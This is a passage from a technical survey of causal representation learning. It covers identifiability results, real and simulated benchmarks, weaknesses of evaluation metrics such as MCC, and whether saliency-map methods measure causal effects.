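Suppose that somebody now collects a second set of pictures after moving the lamp, so that z₂ has mean 2 instead of 0 and nothing else changes. The density of the new data divided by that of the old is

exp(2z₂ − 2)

which depends only on the lamp. In the rotated coordinates, the same ratio is

exp(1.6w₁ + 1.2w₂ − 2)

and the means of both coordinates have shifted, by 1.6 and 1.2. If we know that only one factor changed, we can rule out w.

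Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this idea in their proof for two factors, a cause V₁ and its effect V₂. They take the ratio of the pictures' densities with and without an intervention on V₁. Both densities involve the same decoder and the same mechanism for V₂, so these cancel and the ratio depends only on V₁. If another model treats the intervention as acting on its own first coordinate, the same ratio must depend only on that coordinate. As long as the ratio always rises or always falls with V₁, changing the model's other coordinate leaves both the ratio and V₁ unchanged, so its first coordinate matches V₁.

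The effect V₂ is harder to recover because its usual mechanism also involves V₁. The proof therefore needs a perfect intervention, one that cuts V₂ off from its causes completely. This makes V₂ independent of V₁, which forces the rival's second coordinate to match V₂ alone. A rival could also assign the interventions to the wrong coordinates. The researchers show that this can fit the data only if the mechanisms are finely tuned to one another, which they assume is not the case.

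One intervention for the whole system is generally too few. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a small example with two factors and two measurements:

Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, Z₂ = ε₂

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Both noise terms have variance 1, and an intervention on Z₂ reduces the variance of ε₂ to 1/4. Substituting the first line into the second gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. Another model can therefore take ε₁ and ε₂ as its factors, with no arrow between them. In both models, X₁ and X₂ have variances 20 and 13 and covariance −16 before the intervention, and variances 8 and 6.25 and covariance −7 after it. If the noise is normally distributed, the two models fit both datasets equally well.

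A perfect intervention on Z₁ would rule out the rival, whose first factor is Z₁ + Z₂ and whose second is Z₂. The intervention makes Z₁ independent of Z₂, so Z₁ + Z₂ is correlated with Z₂. But a perfect intervention on the first of the rival's two factors would have made them independent.

### What extra information is enough?

Khemakhem and colleagues proposed the identifiable VAE (iVAE), which receives an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the time, with every picture. The factors must be independent given u, and their distributions must change with u. If k parameters describe the distribution of each of n factors, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u that change these parameters in sufficiently different ways. For example, two normal factors whose means and variances both vary require five values. iVAE then recovers the factors, but their order remains unknown and each may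 be transformed by an invertible function.

If u changes only the means of normal factors, the ambiguity remains, because a rotated model can shift its own means to match. But if some value of u raises the lamp's variance to 4, the covariance of w₁ and w₂ becomes 0.48 × (4 − 1) = 1.44. The rotated model then fails because w₁ and w₂ are no longer independent given u.

iVAE recovers factors that are independent given an auxiliary variable u, rather than causal factors. For example, a lamp and its shadow usually remain dependent when u is the room where someone took the picture. CausalVAE models this dependence, but it needs much more informative labels.

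*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of pictures of the same scene, taken before and after an intervention. Nobody has to record which factor changed. The paper proves that these pairs determine the factors and the causal graph, up to the order of the factors and an invertible function of each one. The proof assumes that the noise stays the same except for the targeted factor, that each intervention is perfect and affects at most one factor, and that every factor is targeted in some of the pairs.

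Their practical model, an implicit latent causal model, encodes each picture as noise terms. An intervention changes exactly one of these terms, even if it affects many objects in the picture, so the model can infer the intervention's target from which term changed. It also learns how the noise terms combine into causal factors, which determines the graph. An earlier version with an explicit graph was harder to train, because learning good factors and learning a good graph each depend on the other.

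Such pairs are counterfactual data, which can be hard to collect. Two frames of a video may approximate a pair, but a cell that dies during measurement cannot be measured again.

*Separate datasets.* Biologists can more easily compare a group of treated cells with a separate untreated group. Squires and colleagues study this case with a linear causal model and a linear decoder. They prove that, alongside data without interventions, one perfect intervention per factor is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. At about the same time, Ahuja and colleagues obtained a result for polynomial decoders, using interventions that set a factor to a fixed value.

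*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth decoder that never maps two settings of the factors to the same picture, but assumes a linear causal model with normal noise. Its method does not require knowing which factor each intervention targets. But if the interventions only weaken or alter the influence of a factor's causes instead of removing it, the method can recover which factors are ancestors of which, but not the factors themselves or the full graph. If every intervention changes only a factor's noise, any graph fits the data.

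Their training method is contrastive, meaning that a network learns by telling two kinds of data apart. For each intervention, it learns to distinguish pictures taken with the intervention from pictures taken without it. The best possible classifier outputs the logarithm of the density ratio, which in this setting has a known form:

g(x) = α − βhₜ(x)² + γhₜ(x) + (w · h(x))²

Here h is the encoder, hₜ is its coordinate for the intervention's target, and α, β, γ and w are learned numbers. The last term comes from the target's original mechanism, so w contains the strengths of the arrows into the target. Because the classifier is restricted to this form, it can classify well only by learning the factors and the graph. As in CausalVAE, a penalty discourages loops in the graph.

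Von Kügelgen and colleagues remove the restrictions on the causal model and the decoder, except for smoothness and invertibility. For more than two factors, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each factor, and the user has to know which two datasets come from interventions on the same factor. The ratio between the densities of those two datasets depends only on the targeted factor, because both interventions remove the influence of that factor's causes.

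Varıcı and colleagues reach a similar result using scores, which are gradients of the log density. An intervention changes the score only in the coordinates of its target and the target's causes, so one can look for an encoding in which these changes affect as few coordinates as possible. Recovering only the graph may require less. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, give conditions for reconstructing it with at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, even if the number of hidden variables is unknown.

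Multiview methods use several views of the same scene or object. Two cameras may show different parts of a scene, or one camera may record the same object in different light. The method encodes each view separately and penalises differences between the parts of the encodings that ought to match. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares this type of constraint with several others. A second requirement, such as reconstructing the picture, stops the encoders from meeting the constraint with trivial encodings. If one camera shows a lamp and a pendulum, and the other shows the pendulum and a clock, the encodings can share only information about the pendulum. When the views have several factors in common, the usual guarantee is only that those factors can be recovered as a group, not individually.

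*Time series with known targets.* CITRIS, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from image sequences and a record of which factors someone intervened on at each step. It predicts each factor's next value from the previous state and a flag for interventions on that factor. For example, it assigns the coordinates that respond to a lamp's flag to the lamp. The method assumes that effects take at least one time step, and a shadow that moves at the same instant as the lamp violates this assumption. CITRIS recovers the part of each factor that the interventions affect, which may take up several coordinates.

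| Extra information | Data needed | Main assumption | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable (Khemakhem and colleagues) | A value of u for each picture, with nk + 1 different values | Factors are independent given u, and more than their means change | Each factor, up to order and an invertible function |
| Before-and-after pairs (Brehmer and colleagues) | The same scene before and after an unknown intervention | Perfect interventions on at most one factor, with other noise unchanged | Factors and graph, up to order and invertible functions |
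| Separate datasets, linear decoder (Squires and colleagues) | Data without interventions, plus one dataset per factor | Linear causal model, perfect interventions | Factors and graph, up to order and scale |
| Separate datasets, nonlinear decoder (Buchholz and colleagues) | The same | Linear causal model with normal noise, perfect interventions | Factors and graph, up to order and scale |
| Separate datasets, unrestricted causal model (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Two paired datasets per factor | Two sufficiently different perfect interventions on each factor | Factors and graph, up to order and invertible functions |
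| Several views | The same scene through different sensors or conditions | The views share some factors | The shared factors as a group |
| Time series (CITRIS) | Sequences with a record of the targets | Effects take at least one time step | The part of each factor that interventions affect |

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that iVAE and several of the interventional results all rely on comparing the factors' log-density under different conditions. Each new condition rules out some of the transformations that would otherwise produce an equally good model, and the factors are identifiable when only harmless transformations remain.

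Most of these theorems also require the picture to determine the factors, so they do not apply when, for example, a lamp is hidden behind a curtain. They assume ideal training as well. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the assumptions behind iVAE's guarantee: infinite data, an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the factors given a picture, and training that finds the global optimum.

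### What one coordinate can tell a reader

Suppose a model's third coordinate is 1 for one picture, 2 for another and 3 for a third. The kind of recovery determines what a reader can conclude from these values.

When latent factors are recovered up to order and scale, each coordinate follows a single factor. The reader does not know which factor it is, what its unit is or which direction is positive, but a step from 1 to 2 on the coordinate represents the same change in the factor as a step from 2 to 3.

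Under this weaker guarantee, an invertible function can stretch a factor's scale unevenly, so only the ranking of its values is meaningful, and that ranking may be reversed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that one then cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, but they prove that one measure of each arrow's strength is the same in all equivalent models. This measure compares the factors' actual distribution with the one that results from cutting the arrow and feeding the effect an independent copy of its cause.

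Recovery up to blocks gives even less information about a single coordinate. If the lamp and the pendulum form a block, w₁ and w₂ are an acceptable answer. The third coordinate depends only on factors in its block, but changing it may change all of them. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, accept this weaker result because the usual assumptions rarely all hold in practice. Their interventions may affect several factors at once and need not be perfect. They recover the set of all targeted factors as one block, provided that the block includes every cause of its members and that the interventions vary enough to cover it. For example, a robot that always nudges the lamp and the pendulum together, in different proportions, could meet these conditions.

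When the factors are recovered only up to linear mixing, each learned coordinate may be a weighted sum of all the factors, so no single coordinate can be interpreted on its own. A linear formula can still extract each factor, but finding it requires labels or further assumptions.

### Discrete factors and repeated training

The rotation argument depends on factors that vary continuously. If two factors can only be 0 or 1, there are four possible combinations, and a rotation by 53 degrees turns most of them into values that are not allowed. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) use this restriction in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*. In their model, binary factors such as "has mastered fractions" affect a limited set of observed variables, such as answers to test questions. They prove that, apart from exceptional parameter values, data without interventions or labels determine the factors up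 to their order. A value of 1 then has a stable meaning without anyone having to fix a scale, as they would for a continuous coordinate.

They state that the causal graph is also identifiable, but their guarantee for the estimation procedure covers only the graph's Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences, so the direction of some arrows may remain undetermined. Many real factors, such as a pendulum's angle, are also not naturally binary.

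A network can learn the same representation every time it is trained without recovering the factors that generated the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same result up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if that result matches the factors that generated the data. Both definitions allow a small error ε.

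For a broad class of networks, including autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues prove that the runs nearly agree up to rotations, reflections and shifts. The error is small if the decoder roughly preserves distances, meaning that small changes in the code cause similarly small changes in the output. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity. None of this requires strong assumptions about the world, but to conclude that the factors are the true ones, the researchers must assume that the real process that turns factors into data also roughly preserves distances. With this assumption, they need no labels or interventions, and their result doesn't contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows for any process.

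Twenty training runs might therefore all converge to w₁ and w₂. Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, because if two runs differ by more than a harmless transformation, at least one of them must be wrong.

### Recovered factors have no names

Even the strongest of these guarantees for continuous factors leaves the coordinates numbered but not named. In Brehmer and colleagues' example of a row of dominoes, one model's variables record whether the first, second or third stone from the front is standing. An equivalent model counts from the back and records whether each stone has fallen. The kind of data they consider cannot distinguish the two models, so someone has to look at the pictures and decide what each variable means. If the model has separated the factors correctly, a few labelled pictures should be enough for this. CITRIS's variables have names from the start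 because its users record the intervention targets, but errors in that record can make the names wrong.

A recovered factor may also correspond to nothing that people have named. In these theorems, the factors are whatever the interventions change one at a time. Squires and colleagues suggest treating the internal state of a cell as the factors and exposure to different small molecules as the interventions, on the assumption that each molecule modifies only one cellular mechanism. A factor found this way could be a combination of proteins that biologists have never considered together. It might be a discovery, or the molecule might have been less selective than assumed. Squires and colleagues provide a statistical test for some consequences of that assumption. But even if a model passes the test, a recovered factor could reliably track something real that biologists cannot identify.

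## Do the methods recover the true factors in practice?

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training. To test the methods without these conditions, researchers need data whose true factors they already know. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) point out in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* that most new methods are tested only on synthetic data made to fit the methods' own assumptions. The researchers instead tested three published methods on a real optical experiment.

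### An optical experiment with five known inputs

The apparatus is a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end, two rotating polarisers and a camera behind them. The five inputs are the brightnesses of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarisers, θ₁ and θ₂. Sensors also measure the lamp's electric current, the two angles and the light at several points.

A polariser lets through only light that vibrates in one direction, so two of them at right angles block most of it. The light that reaches the camera is proportional to

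cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ stands for the light that always leaks through. Turning both polarisers by 10 degrees leaves this brightness unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the angles. However, reflections from the polarisers' frames form a halo at the edge of the picture, and the halo reveals each angle separately. To check that the pictures contain all five inputs, the researchers trained a small network on 5,000 pictures with the true inputs as labels. On 500 new pictures it reached an R² of 0.976, where 1 means perfect prediction.

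A computer sampled the inputs from a linear SCM with Gaussian noise. The researchers took 60,000 pictures, 10,000 without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions that each shifted the mean of one input.

They also built a simulated version as a control. They used a neural network trained on other pictures from the tunnel to generate images for the same inputs, and calculated the sensor readings from physical formulas. The same inputs always give the same picture in the simulation, but pictures from the real tunnel differ slightly because the LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise.

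### What the three methods recovered

Gamella and colleagues trained contrastive CRL, a multiview method and CITRIS five times each. Contrastive CRL, the method of Buchholz and colleagues, learns by distinguishing pictures with an intervention from pictures without one. For this method they report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average correlation between each true factor and its matching coordinate. For CITRIS they report how well the coordinates assigned to a factor predict that factor and the others.

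| Method and score | Ideal | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL, errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, R² for the right factor | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a wrong factor | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Contrastive CRL did fairly well on simulated images and badly on real ones, where its five runs also produced very different graphs. Even on the simulated images, the researchers helped the method by following the original paper and keeping exactly as many arrows as the true graph has. Someone who doesn't know the true graph couldn't do this.

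They attribute the drop to noise, since two sets of pictures are harder to tell apart when they are noisy. This is plausible, but their simulator also smooths out fine detail in the halo, so the real and simulated pictures differ in more than noise. Adding realistic noise to the simulated pictures would help separate the two explanations.

The multiview method looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. When the researchers paired the pictures with sensor readings that depend only on the LEDs, it recovered the colours reasonably well, with an R² of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. When they paired the pictures with an angle sensor, the R² for that angle was only about 0.4.

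This second task looks easier, because the sensor's reading is almost a straight-line function of the angle. The network that processed the sensor readings learned the angle, but the one that processed the pictures didn't. Yet the same picture network reached an R² of 0.993 for the angles when the researchers trained it with labels. The information was in the pictures and the network could extract it, so the problem is probably the multiview training. Results on simulated data were similar. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the colours are easier because a digital picture already stores red, green and blue separately, but they stress that this is a guess made after the fact.

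CITRIS learns from sequences, so the researchers used a separate recording of 100,000 steps for it instead of the 60,000 pictures. At 70% of the steps, the computer set one randomly chosen input to a new value. CITRIS failed to recover the true factors from either real or simulated data. The researchers tried training it for twice as long, using fewer coordinates, and fixing in advance which coordinates belonged to which factor, but none of this helped, and they could not find the cause. However, they left out one step of the original procedure, which uses the true factor values to choose among versions of the model, because a real user would not have those values.

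### Limits, corrections and replies

The light tunnel tests only the mixing function, the step from factors to pictures. Because a computer generated the causal relations among the inputs, the experiment cannot show whether factors in nature follow a linear SCM. A method that fails here will probably fail on harder systems, but success does not guarantee that it works elsewhere.

Gamella and colleagues also chose the methods partly because they had usable code. They first reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers, with help from the contrastive CRL and multiview developers, which makes a simple bug less likely. For the multiview method and CITRIS, they cannot rule out that a different network or more data would have worked.

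Gamella and colleagues later issued corrections after discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the multiview method's developers, and colleagues. The corrections mainly clarify that different inputs produce different pictures and fix a wrong statement about R². Gamella and colleagues also softened the abstract, where they had originally called the tunnel a system where the methods "are expected to work" and written that all of them fail to recover the factors. They now write that the tunnel fits the basic problem setup and that the methods fail to consistently recover the factors. This describes the multiview method more fairly, since it did recover the colours.

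No later method appears to have recovered all five inputs from these pictures. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset for a different task, estimating how the red LED affects a light sensor when the polarisers' angles are hidden. It is given the LED settings, so it does not have to recover them from pictures.

### Why a high score can mislead

Researchers usually cite MCC, R² and a third measure, DCI, as evidence that a method has recovered the factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested these measures on encoders they had defined with formulas instead of training, so they knew exactly how well each encoder separated the factors.

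To compute MCC, one correlates every true factor with every learned coordinate, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and averages the absolute correlations. Suppose that the factors are a lamp's position L and its shadow's length S, both scaled to have variance 1, and that an encoder mixes them:

w₁ = 3L + 2S

w₂ = 2L + 3S

If ρ is the correlation between L and S, both matched correlations, and therefore MCC, equal

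(3 + 2ρ) / √(13 + 12ρ)

When the factors are independent, MCC is 0.83. In the shadow formula from the first section, S = 10 + 2L + A + U, the correlation between L and S is 0.82 if L, A and U are independent and each has variance 1. With that correlation, MCC rises to 0.97, although the encoder mixes the factors exactly as before. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC for such an encoder approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1.

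MCC, the field's most popular score, is least reliable for the factors that causal disentanglement is supposed to separate, because a cause and its effect are usually correlated. In the optical test, the inputs came from an SCM and were correlated, which tends to inflate MCC. The score of 0.285 on real pictures is therefore convincing evidence of failure, while the 0.891 on simulated pictures is less convincing evidence of success.

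MCC has other weaknesses. An encoder that keeps one factor out of ten and drops the rest can still score 1, because MCC counts only matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues also found that pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples and as many factors as coordinates. They advise against trusting MCC when there is more than about one coordinate for every ten samples.

The ratio can't be the whole story, however. Their own approximation for the score of noise, with m coordinates and n samples, is

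√(2 ln m / n)

The formula gives 0.57 for 5 coordinates and 10 samples but 0.11 for 500 coordinates and 1,000 samples, although the ratio of coordinates to samples is the same. A score of 0.83 is therefore mainly a warning about very small samples. The optical test had 5 coordinates and about 6,000 test pictures, for which the formula gives 0.02.

R² is the share of a factor's variance that a predictor can explain from the learned coordinates. Joshi and colleagues found it the most robust of the three measures, and it stayed near zero for noise. But when the predictor uses all the coordinates, R² cannot detect linear mixing. For example, a predictor can compute L and S exactly from w₁ and w₂ above, so R² is 1 for both.

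Computing R² for one coordinate at a time creates a different problem. In the example, a coordinate that records the lamp perfectly and nothing else still predicts the shadow with an R² of 0.67, because the lamp affects the shadow. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that R² measures predictability, not identifiability. Their paper, from Locatello's group, is the closest thing to a published reply to the optical test.

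They show that looking for a high R² value for one factor and low values for the others can be badly misleading. In a simulation with three linked factors, a well-trained coordinate captured only the first, yet its R² values for the three were 0.998, 0.75 and 0.80. When they deliberately mixed the other two factors into the coordinate, the values fell to 0.94, 0.54 and 0.66. Anyone using this test might well have preferred the mixed version.

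DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) trains a predictor for each factor and examines which coordinates the predictor relies on. Komanduri and colleagues used its disentanglement score to compare CausalVAE with iVAE. Joshi and colleagues found that this score can fall almost to zero when an encoder mixes correlated factors, even if no information is lost. Extra coordinates raise the score. For one mixed encoder, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

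### Measures designed for causal factors

Yao and colleagues propose T-MEX, which tests whether each coordinate still depends on each factor once all the other true factors are known. A pure lamp coordinate passes because the shadow's length adds no information about it once the lamp's position is known. T-MEX counts how often the results differ from the intended pattern. In the simulation above, this count averaged 0.12 for the well-trained coordinate and 2.00 for the spoiled one, and it closely tracked the error in a causal effect estimated with these coordinates.

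They also tried T-MEX on videos of ants from a randomised trial of exposure to a pathogen. The task was to recognise grooming and then estimate how exposure affected it. Among models that recognised grooming with more than 80% accuracy, those that failed the T-MEX test had significantly larger errors in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047). But T-MEX requires true values of the factors, here people's annotations of grooming, so it cannot check a factor that nobody has measured.

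*On Causally Disentangled Representations* (Reddy et al., 2022) considers factors that may share a common cause but do not affect each other, and uses two measures. Unconfoundedness is high if no coordinate encodes two factors. Counterfactual generativeness checks that changing a factor's own coordinates changes that factor in the generated pictures, and that changing the other coordinates does not. This second measure also tests the decoder, which MCC does not. It would need adapting for cases where changing one factor should change another, as with a lamp and its shadow.

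For models such as CausalVAE, *Do-Operation Guided Causal Representation Learning with Reduced Supervision Strength* (2022) replaces the usual MIC score with two scores, PosMIC (P), which should be high, and NegMIC (N), which should be low. It combines them as

2P(1 − N) / (P + 1 − N)

A model with P = 0.9 and N = 0.8 gets only 0.33, so a high P cannot hide a bad N.

### Repeating the CausalVAE experiments

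Even a suitable score is of little use if it varies widely between training runs. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, ran the published CausalVAE code ten times. On Pendulum, MIC averaged 69.1 ± 21.7, while Yang and colleagues had reported 95.1 ± 2.4. The best five runs averaged only 81.2. On Flow, MIC averaged 57.3 ± 26.6 instead of the reported 72.1 ± 1.3, although the best five runs averaged 74.1. They could not repeat the experiments on faces because the published code does not include them.

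In a separate comparison on Pendulum, CausalVAE had a MIC of 0.74 and a conditional VAE only 0.43, whereas Yang and colleagues had found almost no difference between CausalVAE and their ConditionVAE. The larger gap may not be evidence for the causal layer, because the two conditional models may have been different. An ordinary conditional VAE passes the labels straight to its decoder, so training does little to make its coordinates represent them.

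CausalVAE's pictures were much worse than the other models'. Its Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones (lower is better), was 169, compared with 15 for the conditional VAE. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed combine eight such measures into one score, which ranks β-VAE first with 0.590 and CausalVAE last with 0.534. I would not put much weight on this ranking. The formula weights every measure equally and rescales three of them using the best and worst values among the three models, so adding a fourth model could change the others' scores.

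### More realistic simulations

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, provide a larger test, with about 200,000 simulated images and 140,000 videos. The 24 scenes include people in rooms, moving objects, robots and traffic, and all the true factors are available. The researchers tried four methods on three image scenes, which show a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes through a material. These are the averages, with a network trained on the true factors for comparison:

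| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Contrastive learning has a very high R² and a low MCC. Its representation contains nearly all the information about the factors, but most coordinates do not correspond to single factors. Contrastive and multiview methods are only supposed to recover factors in groups, so the low MCC is less of a failure than it may seem.

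Chen and colleagues did not tailor these scenes to the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change, for example, compares data from several domains and needs more than the four available. When the researchers generated a new version of the spring scene with enough domains, the method's MCC clearly improved. In another test, they gave it wrong domain labels, and its R² fell as low as −6.77, far worse than always guessing the average. Videos were even harder. On the two scenes the researchers tried, the best of five methods reached an MCC of only 0.25, and iVAE reached 0.19.

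In their optical test, Gamella and colleagues tried to satisfy each method's assumptions about the factors, but their images came from a real camera, which adds noise. CausalVerse has no camera noise, but most of its tests break some of the assumptions. The methods scored low on both, so it is hard to explain the results by noise alone or unsuitable data alone.

Correlated factors can also impair training. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary disentanglement models, which assume independent factors, on pictures with two correlated factors. The models tended to encode the two factors jointly. For example, if large objects usually appear on the left, one coordinate may encode both size and position. Such joint encoding fits the proof by Shen and colleagues that an independent prior can favour an encoder that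 mixes the factors. A few labels were enough to correct a trained model, and weak supervision during training also helped.

### Gene perturbations and checks without ground truth

The most promising scientific use is in cell biology, where researchers can intervene many times but nobody has a list of the true factors. In a typical experiment, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells.

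In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues (2023) study interventions that change how a factor responds to its causes without necessarily cutting it off from them. They prove that, with infinite data and under their assumptions, a model can predict the effects of unseen combinations of interventions. They then train a VAE on cells with one perturbed gene, use it to predict gene activity in cells with two, and check the predictions against measurements of real cells with both perturbations.

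This is a demanding test of prediction that does not require anyone to know the factors, but it is a weaker test of whether the factors are right. Suppose one perturbation raises z₁ by 1 and another raises z₂ by 1. In the rotated coordinates from the section on identifiability, the first changes (w₁, w₂) by (0.6, −0.8) and the second by (0.8, 0.6). Together they give (1.4, −0.2), and undoing the rotation gives a change of 1 in both z₁ and z₂. The rotated model therefore predicts the double perturbation just as well, although neither of its coordinates stands for a single biological process. Zhang and colleagues' model excludes this particular rotation by linking each perturbation to one factor, but good predictions alone do not show that each perturbation acts on only one factor in real cells.

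In *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2023) assume instead that each perturbation affects only a few factors. They used simulated cells to check whether their model recovers the factors. They could not check this on real cells, so they tested how well the model transferred to new perturbations, and models with the sparsity assumption did better than the alternatives. Gamella and colleagues regard real datasets of this kind as illustrations of possible uses, because without known factors nobody can examine in depth whether a method has found the right ones.

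## What do saliency maps measure, and are they only correlational?

A saliency map explains an existing classifier and can be made without first recovering the factors behind the classifier's pictures. Several standard methods for making these maps measure the effects of interventions on a feature, as their formulas show, but critics often call the maps correlational. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that most of these methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associational quantities, which they contrast with the effects of interventions.

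### How five methods score a pixel

Let f(x) be a network's score for one class, such as "husky", and let xᵢ be one pixel of the picture x. None of the methods below changes the network's weights.

The *input gradient* is

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

A gradient-based saliency map measures how fast the score changes when one pixel changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. It can miss the effects of larger changes. Suppose the score is min(2b, 1), where b is a pixel's brightness, and b is 0.8. The score is already at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero, although blackening the pixel would lower the score to 0.

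*Integrated gradients* address this by starting from a baseline picture x′, often a black one, and moving the whole picture gradually from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first 62.5% of the way and 0 after that, so the pixel gets a score of 0.8 × 2 × 0.625 = 1. The scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). But since all the pixels change together, a pixel's score may differ from the effect of changing it alone. If f = x₁x₂ and both pixels are 1, each gets a score of 0.5 relative to a black baseline, although blackening either one would reduce f from 1 to 0.

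*Occlusion* covers a patch P, for instance with a grey square, and leaves the rest of the picture as it was:

f(x) − f(x with P covered)

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) changes many parts of the picture at random, runs the network on each altered copy and fits a linear formula to the results:

f(z) ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ

For images, zᵢ usually records whether region i is visible or hidden. Copies closer to the original get more weight. The coefficient bᵢ estimates the average effect of showing region i while the other regions vary at random, much as a randomised trial would.

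*Grad-CAM* works inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer. Each channel Aᵏ of this layer is a coarse grid that records where the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in a channel to get a weight wₖ, and then computes

max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The gradient here describes a slight change to one activation while the others in the layer stay fixed. In a network such as ResNet-50, which averages each channel and then applies a linear layer, the sum at a position is exactly how much the score would fall if all the activations there were zero. Each activation may depend on a large part of the picture, however, so the bright area need not contain the pixels responsible.

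### Causal effects on the output

These calculations change something in the input or inside the network and determine how the output changes. In the notation of structural causal models, occluding a patch P with grey is do(P = grey), applied to the network's own computation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, treat the gradient as an estimate of a pixel's causal influence. Even Sarpong and Commey describe replacing features with reference values as a "hard intervention".

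Gradient and occlusion methods don't measure correlation, so "correlational" is the wrong word for how they work. Suppose a background pixel is usually bright when the husky score is high, but the network gives this pixel zero weight. Its brightness is correlated with the score, yet its gradient and its occlusion effect are both zero. Integrated gradients and LIME summarise the effects of many changes instead of reporting the effect of one, but they don't use correlations in the training data either.

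People who call saliency maps correlational often have other complaints in mind, and some of these are justified. One is that the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square covers a husky's face, the network may react to the square as well as to the missing face. The effect on the output is real, but it may reveal little about how the network treats ordinary photographs. Filling the gap with whatever usually accompanies the rest of the picture is more realistic, but it brings correlations back in. This is why observational Shapley values assigned importance to body mass index in a model that did not use it.

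Saliency methods also ignore relations among features in the world. For example, if a classifier depends only on a lamp's shadow, the lamp's pixels get a score of zero, even though moving the real lamp would move the shadow and change the output.

### The suppressor example

Readers may also mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a small example of this. A model receives two measurements:

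x₁ = signal + disturbance

x₂ = disturbance

The label is the signal, which is 1 or −1 and independent of the disturbance. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels the disturbance and always gives the correct label. For example, if the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 3, the model receives x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3 and outputs 1.

The gradient gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give 4 and −3, as does replacing each measurement with zero. LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the gradient. All of these methods treat x₂ as important, although x₂ is unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

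Whether this is a mistake depends on what a reader concludes from the score:

| Statement about x₂ | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing x₂ in the input, with x₁ fixed, changes the output | Yes | The output is x₁ − x₂ |
| The model predicts better with x₂ than without it | Yes | x₂ removes the disturbance from x₁ |
| x₂ helps to predict the label once x₁ is known | Yes | The difference between them is the signal |
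| x₂ helps to predict the label by itself | No | The disturbance is independent of the signal |
| Changing the disturbance in the world changes the label | No | The label depends only on the signal |
| Changing the disturbance in the world changes the output | No | x₁ and x₂ change by the same amount |

The first and last rows both describe an intervention on the disturbance, but with opposite results. Editing x₂ in the model's input breaks its link with x₁, whereas a change in the real disturbance affects both measurements and cancels out.

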